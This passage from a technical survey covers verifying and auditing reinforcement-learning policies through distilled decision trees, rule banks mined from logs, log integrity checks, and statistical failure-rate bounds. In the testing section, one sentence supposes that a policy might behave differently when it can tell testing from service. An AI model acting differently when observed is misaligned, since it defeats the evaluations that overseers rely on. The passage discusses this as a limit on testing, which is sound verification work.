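One way to close this gap is to prove that the tree and the network agree. Each leaf of the tree assigns one action to a box of states, so a single-decision check can test whether the network takes that action throughout the box. On the cart, the check would succeed at 1 and 2 m/s and return a counterexample such as 7 m at 3 m/s. Since the cart never speeds up, a proof about the tree would then also hold for the network on all runs that start at 1 or 2 m/s. For a large network and a tree with many leaves, this check could be as hard as verifying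 the network directly.

#### A swarm of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) set out to certify networks by analysing decision trees distilled from them. The networks control simulated drones that exchange messages while capturing targets on a 20 × 20 grid. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 questions, and fidelity to the networks was 97.9%. A probabilistic model checker calculated a 0.3% chance of collision, below the 1% limit. The trees met all five safety requirements and 16 of the 18 requirements overall.

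Farooq and Iqbal also prove a limit on how much worse the network can be:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H·ε

where p is the probability of a failure, H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the limit is 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so the limit is useless here, as they acknowledge. A fidelity of 97.9% sounds high, but if disagreements were independent, a drone's tree and network would agree throughout a 200-step run less than 2% of the time.

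The evidence for the networks therefore comes from simulation. In 10,000 runs, drones controlled by the networks collided 0.2% of the time. The three safety figures that Farooq and Iqbal compared differed between the networks and the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the chance of capturing every target differed by 4.4 points. These runs are good evidence about the networks, but that evidence doesn't depend on the trees. The runs also cover only random starting positions like those in training, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that drones starting close together could behave differently.

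Even the trees' collision figures are not strict limits, because they depend on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could raise the figure by as much as 1.68 percentage points, and wrongly say the total would still be well below 1%. An error that large would raise their figure of 0.41% to about 2.1%.

### When fidelity and return disagree

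Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, proposed a method called SILVER, which turns Shapley values into a readable policy. It groups states by their Shapley values, finds states on the borders between groups and fits a simple formula to them. For one CartPole agent, the result was

f = −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a rate of change. The sign of f determines which way to push.

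SILVER was designed for simple tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari games by labelling each border state with the network's chosen action. They used one border state per pair of actions, or 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner, which are very few examples for copying a whole policy. One copy for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action as its network in 82.9% of states but scored poorly in the game. A tree for RoadRunner matched its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network.

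Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, then dropped the border states and fitted copies to every state from 1,000 of the network's runs. Besides trees, they tried *logistic regression*, which here scores each action using a weighted sum of the inputs, and *linear regression*, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the network's.

| Game and training algorithm | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
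|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression did badly because action numbers are only labels, so a prediction halfway between actions 6 and 8 is not a reason to choose action 7.

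In the last row, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned less than half the network's return and logistic regression earned almost twice as much. A copy that outperforms the original by this much may be worth deploying, but it is a poor predictor of what the original will do. The trees learned only from states the network visited, the approach VIPER was meant to improve on, and this may explain some of their losses on LunarLander.

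A perfect match between the tree and the network can also be uninformative. The A2C agents for both Atari games each chose the same action in every recorded state, so a tree with one leaf copied each agent exactly.

### Programs, rules and trees trained directly

Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a fixed number, but a program can also do arithmetic. The program "Brake if distance < 2 × speed + 1.5" copies the cart's network exactly at every speed, including its mistake at 3 m/s.

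*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding such programs. An engineer supplies a small programming language and a *sketch*, an outline of the program with gaps to fill. The method trains a network, then searches for a program whose actions are as close as possible to the network's. According to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), the method collects its examples with DAgger. Verma and colleagues applied it to a car-racing simulator, where the programs could use recent sensor readings, such as engine speed.

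The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the programs' performance as satisfactory but below that of the networks. The gap is smaller on simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, where a program in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) did almost as well as the network it came from. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that uses counterexamples to find a program that both stays close to the network and avoids unsafe states.

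The sketch partly determines what the copy does in unseen states. Suppose the cart's sketch is "brake if distance < a × speed + b". The whole-metre training runs are consistent with values of a and b that put the braking threshold for a speed of 3 m/s anywhere between 6 and 9 m. The network's threshold of 7.5 m is in that range, but the data give no reason to choose it over the other values there. The tree's threshold of 5.5 m is outside the range.

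Another approach is to learn a list of if-then rules from a trained policy. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, made such lists shorter by allowing several actions to count as equally good in a state. On a grid where the goal is in the top right corner, moving up is often as good as moving right. If each example gives one of the two at random, a standard rule learner has to fit a meaningless pattern. Their learner accepts either action, so one rule can cover many more states. They then run the rules in the environment and refine them where performance suffers.

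Shorter rules can be less faithful to the network. The single rule "brake below 5.5 m" is enough to prevent crashes at both of the cart's training speeds. But at 1 m/s, a cart that reaches 5 m would stop 4 m from the wall under this rule and 2 m under the network. Such a rule could replace the network, but it would mislead someone auditing the network's decisions.

Training a tree or a set of rules directly avoids the problem of transfer, because there is no network to compare it with, but good performance can be much harder to achieve. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older direct method on cart-pole, its tree scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER's trees scored 200. More recent results are better. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* that policies made of many rules matched or exceeded DQN, A2C and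 PPO in seven classic environments.

### What readability is worth

Human reviewers, unlike verifiers, need a tree to be readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can trace the path from a state to an action even in a huge tree, but nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that reviewers read only the parts of a tree that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

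Smaller trees may leave out too much of the network's behaviour. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) produced a 199-node tree whose first choice matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. That action was among the tree's top three in 99.9% of states, but a controller carries out only one action. Adding nodes did not necessarily help, since a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched the network in only 63.3% of states.

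A published tree may also differ from the one the researchers tested. Qian and colleagues show trees cut to three levels of questions, but they measured fidelity and return on the full trees, so those results do not describe the policies shown.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out a tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states and to rate their trust in it. The questions seem to be about the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, because they give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which that tree uses. The path they trace through the new tree instead uses features 7, 11 and 13, with thresholds of about 20 or less. With either tree, the task tests whether people can follow branches, which is much easier than predicting what the network will do in a new situation.

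#### Features with and without meaning

One path in the new Ms. Pac-Man tree selects action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This rule is precise, but nobody knows what the features mean. A neural network computes all 16 features from the screen, so deploying the tree would still require a network. A proof about the tree would cover sets of feature values, and someone would still have to establish which images produce those values. The LunarLander trees are far easier to understand because they test quantities such as vertical speed and rotation.

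Hand-made features can keep a tree small and meaningful. If an engineer gives the cart's tree the quantity d − 2v, the tree can copy the network at every speed with a single test of whether that quantity is below 1.5. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly gave a pendulum-balancing tree an "urgency" feature, which let it approximate diagonal boundaries with only seven levels. The tree balanced the pendulum but switched abruptly between forces, which could wear out real hardware.

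On the drone task, fidelity was 78.2% with the raw observations and 97.9% with features that Farooq and Iqbal designed. Designing such features requires someone who understands the task, and a certifier has to check both the tree and the code that calculates the features.

#### Harder tasks

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees limited to a size of 1,024. These are five of its ten tasks:

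| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (simulated walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did well on the simpler tasks but lost 44% of the return on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. The size limit, which the researchers chose to save computation, may partly explain these losses. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used a tree of 9,757 nodes to copy a HalfCheetah network and lost only 4% of the return, though their network was much weaker, with a return of 4,189. They did not report proving any property of that tree.

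## Auditing a policy through rules induced from its logs

VIPER can query the network for its action in any state, but an auditor sometimes has only a log of what the policy did. A *rule bank* is a list of condition-action rules induced from such a log, for example "if the cart is less than 5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it brakes". An auditor can read the rules, compare them with those of other policies, and trace each one to the logged decisions behind it.

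Inducing rules from logs is a form of *specification mining*, which *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) defines as deriving logical properties from demonstrations. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) describes an early method for checking a planning program. An expert writes a rule but leaves some values blank, such as x in "at 2 m/s, brake if the distance is below x". A solver picks the x that explains as many logged actions as possible, and the method flags the other actions as unexpected.

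Liu tests how much rules induced from a policy's logs reveal without an expert's template. The eight CartPole and eight Acrobot policies in the study are small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, each trained for only 300 runs. The study can therefore show that inferring a policy's behaviour from its rules sometimes fails, but not how often this happens with larger policies.

### From a log to a rule bank

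Liu's method has four steps:

1. Before training, take random actions in the environment and use the resulting states to divide each state variable into four ranges, each containing about a quarter of the values. Keep these ranges fixed for every agent.
2. Log every training decision and assign its state to a cell of the resulting grid. CartPole has four state variables, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4,096.
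3. In each cell, find the agent's most frequent action. The rule's *support* is the number of times the agent chose that action there, and its *confidence* is that number as a share of all decisions in the cell.
4. Admit the rule if its support is at least 8 and its confidence at least 0.70.

A cell with no admitted rule is a *blind spot*. Sharing one grid makes the banks of different agents comparable. When each agent had its own grid, the same label could refer to different states, because the boundaries differed by up to 0.157 units.

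Suppose the cart's grid divides distance into steps of 5 m, and the log contains equal numbers of runs that start at 2 m/s from odd and even whole-metre distances of at least 10 m. In the cell from 5 m up to 10 m, the policy coasts at 9 and 7 m and brakes at 5 m in runs from odd distances, and coasts at 8 and 6 m in runs from even distances. It coasts in four of every five decisions, so the bank contains the rule "5–10 m at 2 m/s: coast" with a confidence of 0.80. The rule is wrong at 5 m, where the policy brakes. The log has no decisions at 3 m/s, so every cell at that speed is a blind spot.

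### Checking the log

Rules are only as trustworthy as the log they come from. One of Liu's two checks on the log, *replay*, runs the environment again from the recorded random seed with the recorded actions, and requires every state, reward and ending to match the log exactly. Liu replayed more than 2.8 million steps, and all of them matched.

A *hash chain* makes later changes to the log detectable. A hash function H turns any record into a short code that changes if the record does. Each code also depends on the previous one:

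h_t = H(h_{t−1} followed by record t)

Changing one record breaks the chain from that point on. When Liu altered the reward in the first record of a 100,000-decision log, the checker rejected the log at step 1.

Neither check shows that the recorder was honest. Someone who rewrote the log could recompute all the codes, and the change would go undetected unless an independent party already held the original final code. Replay uses the recorded actions, so a log of another policy's decisions would replay perfectly. An auditor can rule this out only by running the policy on the logged states and comparing its actions with the recorded ones. Exact replay requires a repeatable simulator, so it cannot be done for a log from a physical machine.

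### Six separate properties

Liu argues that "auditable" is too vague to be a single grade and divides it into six properties, of which a policy can have some but not others.

| Property | Check | What a pass leaves open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | replay and hash chain | why the policy acted as it did | passed |
| Lossless coding | the compressed log restores the original exactly | what the policy learned, and whether compression saves space | passed |
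| Rule coverage | how many new states have a rule | whether the policy is correct | varied widely |
| Behavioural agreement | how often two policies choose the same action in new states | whether they share a common core | near the guessing rate |
| Composition quality | the return of a policy that combines several rule banks, and how it reached its decisions | whether it resolves conflicts in the best way | mixed |
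| Value-model reliability | the accuracy of estimated returns on new data | whether one can safely combine policies by comparing those estimates | failed |

The compressed logs were 8% to 10% larger than those produced by gzip, an ordinary compression program, so they were useful only as a check. The value model failed because its estimates hardly varied between states. A policy that used them to choose among the eight agents' actions scored 9.34 out of 500 on CartPole.

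### Matching rules, different behaviour

In the most important result, two CartPole agents had rule banks with an overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of all the rules found in either bank were in both. The banks shared 77 conditions and gave the same action for each. An auditor comparing the banks could reasonably have concluded that the agents behaved alike.

Liu then collected 5,000 new states from each agent's runs and ran both networks on all 10,000. The networks output the same action for 51.38% of the states. Always guessing the most common action of the agent whose run produced the state would have been right 51.32% of the time.

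The counts show why the two figures are so close. On the first agent's states, that agent pushed left 2,472 times and right 2,528 times, while the second pushed right every time. On the second agent's states, the second pushed left 2,604 times and right 2,396 times, while the first pushed left in all but six. Each agent failed to distinguish between the states the other visited and took the same action in almost all of them. That action happened to be the other agent's slightly more common one, so agreement had to be almost exactly the guessing rate, even though neither agent was acting randomly.

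This was only one of 28 pairs. The first agent reached the maximum of 500, while the second averaged about 131, the lowest of the eight. Disagreement between a good agent and a poor one is not surprising, but nothing in the rules indicated it, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to reveal how policies differ.

#### Two explanations and how to separate them

Liu offers two explanations. The cells may be too coarse, so two policies share a rule for a cell but differ on many states within it. Or the agents may visit different states, so their shared rules provide little information about the states where the agents differ.

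Two cart policies can produce the same rules and still act differently. A second policy that brakes only below 4.5 m at 2 m/s would, from the same starting positions, get the same two rules at that speed as the original: brake below 5 m, and coast from 5 to 10 m. Yet the two policies differ at 5 m, inside a shared cell, and they could differ completely at 3 m/s, where neither bank has a rule.

A third possibility is that the rules accurately describe how the agents acted during training but not how the finished agents act. The rules came from actions sampled throughout training, including its early stages, whereas the agreement test used the finished networks.

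The first step is to sort the 10,000 states by whether both banks have a rule for the state's cell. If the agents agree in the shared cells and differ elsewhere, they differ because they visited different states. If they also differ in the shared cells, either the cells are too coarse or the log is out of date. A finer grid would test the first possibility, and inducing the rules again with the finished networks' actions would test the second.

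The existing data would also allow a simpler check. The second agent pushed right in all of the first agent's states. If any of those states lies in a cell where the second agent's own rule is to push left, that rule is wrong about the finished network.

Liu reports that a CartPole bank matched its own agent on an average of 88.7% of the new states it covered. This suggests that coarse cells are not the whole explanation, at least for the states an agent normally visits. But each bank covered an average of only 47.7% of its agent's steps, so there could be many differences elsewhere.

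#### Other evidence on agreement

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat differences between training runs as a general problem. They define a training algorithm's consistency as the average difference between two of its policies, measured over states that all its policies visit. This resembles Liu's test, but averages over many runs rather than comparing one pair. To reduce the differences, they train two value estimates at once and keep the policy more random where the estimates disagree. Across 18 control tasks, this reduced the divergence between policies by up to a factor of 100 and the variance in return by about half, though training needed somewhat more data.

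Policies that behave identically can also have different descriptions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks to imitate the same expert and used a model checker to find those that chose the same action in every reachable state. Saliency rankings, which order inputs by importance, still differed between some of these networks. An auditor comparing the rankings could therefore have concluded that policies with the same behaviour behaved differently.

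Gross and colleagues' method compares behaviour exactly, but it needs a finite model of the environment and covers only the states reachable in that model. When they changed the environment, a combination of the matching networks could do better than a single one. Some of the networks must therefore have behaved differently in the new states, because combining networks that always agree gains nothing.

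### Coverage and blind spots

The 193 CartPole cells and 608 Acrobot cells with rules are totals for eight banks combined. On average, a single bank has rules for about 60% of those CartPole cells and about 35% of those Acrobot cells. In CartPole, 38 cells have rules in all eight banks, and the banks give the same action in each. In Acrobot, only two cells have rules in every bank, and the banks do not all give the same action in either.

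Coverage is much higher when measured on the states a policy visits. Liu's combined policy, built from the eight banks, had a rule for 98.3% of its steps on CartPole and 95.7% on Acrobot, but the same Acrobot rules cover only 15% of the grid. The 95.7% figure describes familiar states, so a certificate for unseen states needs to report the share of a fixed operating region that the rules cover.

Raising the confidence threshold makes the gaps larger. In a pilot with two agents, Liu required a confidence of 0.90, and no rule applied to any of the combined policy's decisions. The cart's coasting rule, with a confidence of 0.80, would also have failed this threshold. One likely reason is that the agents sampled their actions at random during training, which lowers the confidence of even a good rule.

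Rule induction can work even with a high accuracy threshold. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) required 90% accuracy and still obtained many usable rules from policies for Pac-Man and simulated driving. They logged finished policies, and each rule tested only a few features. For example, one Pac-Man rule was not to go north if there is a wall to the north. It did not test the other 68 features, so it applied in many states.

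#### Finer cells

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, provide some evidence on cell size. They induced rules from at least 10,000 logged steps in each of four environments. Using five ranges per feature instead of two made the cells smaller, so each contained fewer examples. The average match with the logged actions rose from 74.7% to 80.2%, but the share of logged states without a rule also rose, from 2.1% to 5.0%.

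The position of the boundaries mattered too. On MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, rules matched 81.8% of logged actions when the boundaries were placed where the action changed, and 68.3% when they were placed at each feature's median or similar points. Liu derived boundaries from random play without considering where the agents' actions changed, so placing them at those changes would be an obvious improvement to try.

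Rules can match most of a policy's logged actions and still be useless as a description of it. With two ranges per feature, Terra and colleagues' CartPole rules matched 73.2% of logged actions and covered all but 1.7% of logged states. When used to control the cart, however, they earned only about 17% of the highest return recorded for that task.

#### Rules without blind spots

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) avoid blind spots by querying the policy as well as logging it. They cluster the visited states, add random noise to the cluster centres and query the policy in each resulting state. They then divide the whole state space with sloping boundaries and fit a simple formula for the action in each region. For the cart, a single sloping boundary, d − 2v = 1.5, would reproduce the policy at every speed.

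Every state then has a rule, but the noise is small, so the queries stay close to familiar states and the rules far from them are guesses. Since there are no longer blind spots to show where evidence is missing, an auditor should ask for the queried states along with the rules.

### Forcing a policy to follow its rules

Liu tested on CartPole whether rules describing what an agent has learned can also help it learn. Whenever an agent entered a cell with a rule, it could take only that rule's action. The average score across eight agents fell from 327.0 to 271.6. The four agents that reached 500 without this restriction scored between 96.1 and 403.2 with it. Three of the other four improved, one from 153.8 to 500.

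Two flaws in the procedure help to explain the damage. The first is that the network learns nothing from steps where its action is forced. The training algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the actions the agent chooses, but a forced action has a probability of 1 whatever probability the network assigned to it. Between 37% and 74% of training steps had forced actions.

The program also counted actions that the rules had forced as evidence for those rules. It updated them every 50 runs using a log that now included the forced actions, which made up 68% of the observations behind the final rules. It never withdrew a rule. Coverage rose from 47.7% to 76.1% of steps, which on its own would have suggested that the description was improving, but the network's agreement with its own rules fell from 88.7% to 67.6%.

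The rules stayed active during these tests, so the scores measure the network and rules together. One agent scored 96.1 with its rules and 486.4 without them, but the eight networks averaged 225.1 without rules, so the rules usually helped the networks that had trained with them. As with an override, a certificate has to state which combination of network and rules it covers.

Tappler and colleagues had much more success by enforcing rules only after training. They first used known symmetries to extend each rule to similar situations. For example, they extended the Pac-Man rule about a wall to the north to the other three directions. They then ran the policy with each set of extended rules enforced and looked for a significant rise in reward, which would mean the policy had failed to learn the general version of its own rule.

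Between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed such a weakness in the Pac-Man policies, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated sets. The driving results were less convincing, because random rules exposed more weaknesses on three of the five tasks. Combining the useful rule sets raised the average score on the largest Pac-Man level from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while doubling the training time gave no improvement. The two results are compatible because the researchers kept only rules that had already raised the reward, whereas Liu enforced every admitted rule.

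### Sampled actions and most likely actions

During training, Liu's agents sampled their actions, so an agent that gave one action a probability of 60% chose it about 60% of the time. In the tests, the agents always took their most likely action. These are two different policies, even though the network is the same, and on Acrobot the difference was large.

The combined policy looks up the current cell in all eight banks and follows the matching rule with the highest confidence. In a blind spot, it averages the networks' action scores and takes the best action. On Acrobot a return of −500 means that the arm never reached its target within the time limit, and all eight networks scored −500 when they took their most likely actions. Liu induced the rules once from the sampled training actions and once from the most likely actions on the same logged states. As a comparison, another version picked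 one of the matching rules at random:

| Rules induced from | Highest confidence decides | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | −443.37 | −187.02 |
| Most likely actions | −141.77 | −234.26 |

Choosing by confidence was far worse than choosing at random with the sampled actions, but better with the most likely actions. Coverage hardly changed, and the matching rules still disagreed on nearly 90% of decisions, so the improvement came from the new action labels. The cause is not fully clear, since relabelling may also have removed the decisions of earlier, less trained versions of the agents. On CartPole, the same change lowered the score slightly, from 205.96 to 191.41.

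Auditors should induce rules from the policy in the form in which it will run. A rule's confidence measures only how consistently the agent chose an action, so a rule with high confidence can still describe a wrong choice.

The combined policy's performance is also a poor guide to that of its source networks. On Acrobot it succeeded where all eight networks failed. On CartPole it scored 205.96, while the networks averaged 330.86 individually and reached 500 when Liu averaged their action scores. Unlike with an average of networks, an auditor can see which rule led to each decision and where the banks disagreed, but still has to establish the combined policy's performance separately.

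### Mining rules about whole runs

A bank of condition-action rules describes single decisions, but reasonable single decisions can add up to a crash, as in the cart example. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, PriTL, that mines rules about whole runs instead. PriTL takes one group of policies that behave well and another that behave badly. It tries temporal logic formulas, shortest first, and uses a model of the environment to calculate how likely each policy is to satisfy them. It returns a short formula that separates the two groups.

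In one test, the agents crossed a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. Ten had learned to reach a campsite and avoid the holes, and ten had learned only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, PriTL found that the first group stayed out of the holes with a probability above 0.76 and the second did not.

However, the formula depends on the examples. In another test, the good agents had learned to visit campsite a and then campsite b. With ten policies as examples, PriTL's formula included only reaching b. With more examples, it included both campsites but still not their order. A mined formula only has to distinguish the given policies, so it can omit part of what the good ones do. Using one as a requirement is therefore unsafe without checking it against what the designers intended.

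### How a rule bank can serve an audit

A rule bank is most useful as a list of hypotheses about the finished policy. Each rule, like a leaf of a decision tree, assigns one action to a box of states, so an auditor with access to the network can use a verifier to check whether the policy takes that action throughout the box. The outermost boxes have no outer limit, so the auditor has to use the limits of the operating region.

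For the cart, the verifier would prove the rule "0–5 m at 2 m/s: brake". It would reject "5–10 m at 2 m/s: coast" and return a counterexample such as 5 m. Splitting the cell at 5.5 m gives two rules that are true everywhere they apply. If the network is too large to verify, the auditor can test each rule on new states spread across the whole cell. States from the policy's own runs are not enough, because Liu's two agents differed most clearly on each other's states.

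The report should also give the share of the operating region that is blind spots, which show where to look next. Tappler and colleagues' idea of extending rules can supply hypotheses there. The cart's bank has no rules at 3 m/s, but it contains "brake below 5 m at 2 m/s". The cart needs 3 m more to stop from 3 m/s than from 2 m/s, which suggests the rule "brake below 8 m at 3 m/s". A verifier would reject this rule too, with a counterexample such as 7.8 m, where the cart coasts and then crashes.

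A proved rule can still describe dangerous behaviour, such as coasting at 7.5 m and 3 m/s, so the auditor also has to compare the policy's rules with the rules derived from requirements.

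## Testing: failure rates and the search for counterexamples

Testing requires only the ability to run a policy, so it is possible even when the network is too large to verify or nobody can write down the environment's dynamics. Random runs that resemble ordinary use can give an upper bound on how often the policy fails. Rare failures may never appear in such runs, so testers also search for them in situations where the policy is most likely to fail.

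### Limiting the failure rate

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of all runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the earlier example of 300 clean runs, setting this chance to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If k of the runs fail, the exact binomial limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

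Σ [ n! / (i!(n − i)!) ] · pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

For 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Failures | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.69% |

These limits hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and counts every run. Suppose a developer tests each version of a policy with 300 runs and retrains it whenever a run fails. A version that fails on 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing. Even if retraining leaves this failure rate unchanged, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass.

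The choice of runs matters even more. Suppose a tester runs the cart 1,000 times, starting at 1 or 2 m/s and always with enough room to stop. No run ends in a crash, so the limit is 0.3%, but it is valid only for the starts that the tester used. In service, 2% of runs start at 3 m/s, at distances spread evenly from 10 to 13 m. The cart crashes from 10.5 m up to 12 m, which is half of that range, so the true crash rate is 1%.

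If the tester had drawn 1,000 starts from actual service, the chance of seeing no crash would have been 0.004%. With 100 starts it would have been 37%. Running 300 tests at each speed would be even better, because rare speeds would then be tested as often as common ones. About half of the cart's runs at 3 m/s would crash.

All these calculations also assume that the policy behaves the same in tests as in service, which may be false for a policy that can distinguish the two.

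### Guarantees for new environments

A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles in 1,000 rooms will usually do somewhat worse in new ones, because developers chose its policy for its success in the original rooms. The binomial limit therefore requires rooms not used in training. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let developers use the same rooms for training and for the guarantee, but add a penalty.

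Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied these bounds to robots. Their method has three steps:

1. Before looking at any training environments, assign a probability to each candidate policy. Call this distribution P₀.
2. Run the policies in N randomly drawn environments and choose a new distribution P that favours the successful ones.
3. In service, draw a policy at random from P.

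If every run has a cost between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of training environments:

expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much P differs from P₀. The penalty grows with the data's influence on the choice of policy. If 50 policies are equally likely under P₀ and training selects one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. With δ at 1%, the penalty is then 8 percentage points for 1,000 environments and 2.6 points for 10,000.

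Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that uses a distance sensor to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. The cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for a run without one, so the expected cost is the collision rate. The guarantees below come from a tighter version of the bound and hold with 99% confidence. The measured collision rates come from 100,000 new environments.

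| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The guarantee for 1,000 environments is quite close to the measured rate. A simple test on another 1,000 environments would give a slightly tighter bound, since 88 collisions would put the limit at about 11% with the same confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when environments are hard to collect. They are less useful for this vehicle, because each simulated run takes about a hundredth of a second.

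The researchers also trained a policy for a small drone in simulation, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which fits the guarantee but is weak evidence. From those flights alone, one could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 28%.

*Conformal prediction* is simpler because it needs only the order of the results. Suppose a tester runs the cart 99 times and records how close it comes to the wall each time. If the next run comes from the same distribution, it is as likely as any other to be the closest of the 100. The chance that the cart comes closer to the wall than in any earlier run is therefore at most 1%. This bound needs no assumption about the policy or the shape of the distribution.

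The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of closer runs is below 3%, which is also the binomial limit for 99 clean runs.

### When service differs from testing

Majumdar and colleagues extended their guarantee to cases where the environments in service come from a different distribution. The developer has to supply a number B and assume that the divergence of the service distribution from the training distribution is no larger than B. If c is the limit on the failure rate under training conditions, the limit in service is the largest c′ that satisfies

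c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln[(1 − c′)/(1 − c)] ≤ B

In their test, obstacles were on average 0.11 m larger in radius in service than in training, a difference equal to 41% of the robot's radius. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed maximum collision rate was 19.7% and the measured rate was 8.2%. The ordinary guarantee assumes no change and was 7.0%, below the measured rate. Doubling the number of environments lowered the first guarantee only to 18.5%, because the allowance for the change does not shrink with more data.

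Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had designed both distributions. A developer who does not know the service conditions has to guess B, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that guess is.

A guarantee based on a limit on divergence can handle conditions that become more common in service, but not conditions that never occurred in testing. In the cart example, if 0.5% of test runs start at 3 m/s, compared with 2% of runs in service, and nothing else changes, B is 0.0128. An upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in testing then becomes about 1.5% in service, which covers the true rate of 1%. If no test run starts at 3 m/s, the divergence is infinite, and no value of B is large enough.

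Another approach is to weight each test run by how often its conditions will occur in service relative to how often they occur in the tests. Conformal prediction has a weighted version based on the same idea. The tester has to know these ratios, and again every condition that occurs in service must have some chance of appearing in the tests.

### Statistical model checking

The probabilistic model checkers described earlier calculate a failure probability from a complete model. *Statistical model checking* estimates it by running the model many times and checking each run against a rule, which avoids exploring every state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version by Gros and colleagues in which the network chooses the actions and a formal model determines the outcomes. This method doesn't require access to the network's internals,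 but someone has to write an executable formal model.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines this kind of checking with training. A scenario is a start state and a sequence of disturbances.

1. Start with a small set of scenarios.
2. Train a policy that obeys the safety rule in all of them and earns as high a minimum return as possible. The method uses an *evolution strategy*, which makes random changes to the network's weights and moves towards the changes that work best.
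3. Run the policy in new random scenarios. If enough runs pass in a row, stop and issue a certificate.
4. Otherwise, add the failed scenarios to the set and train again.

The certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or a return below the stated minimum.

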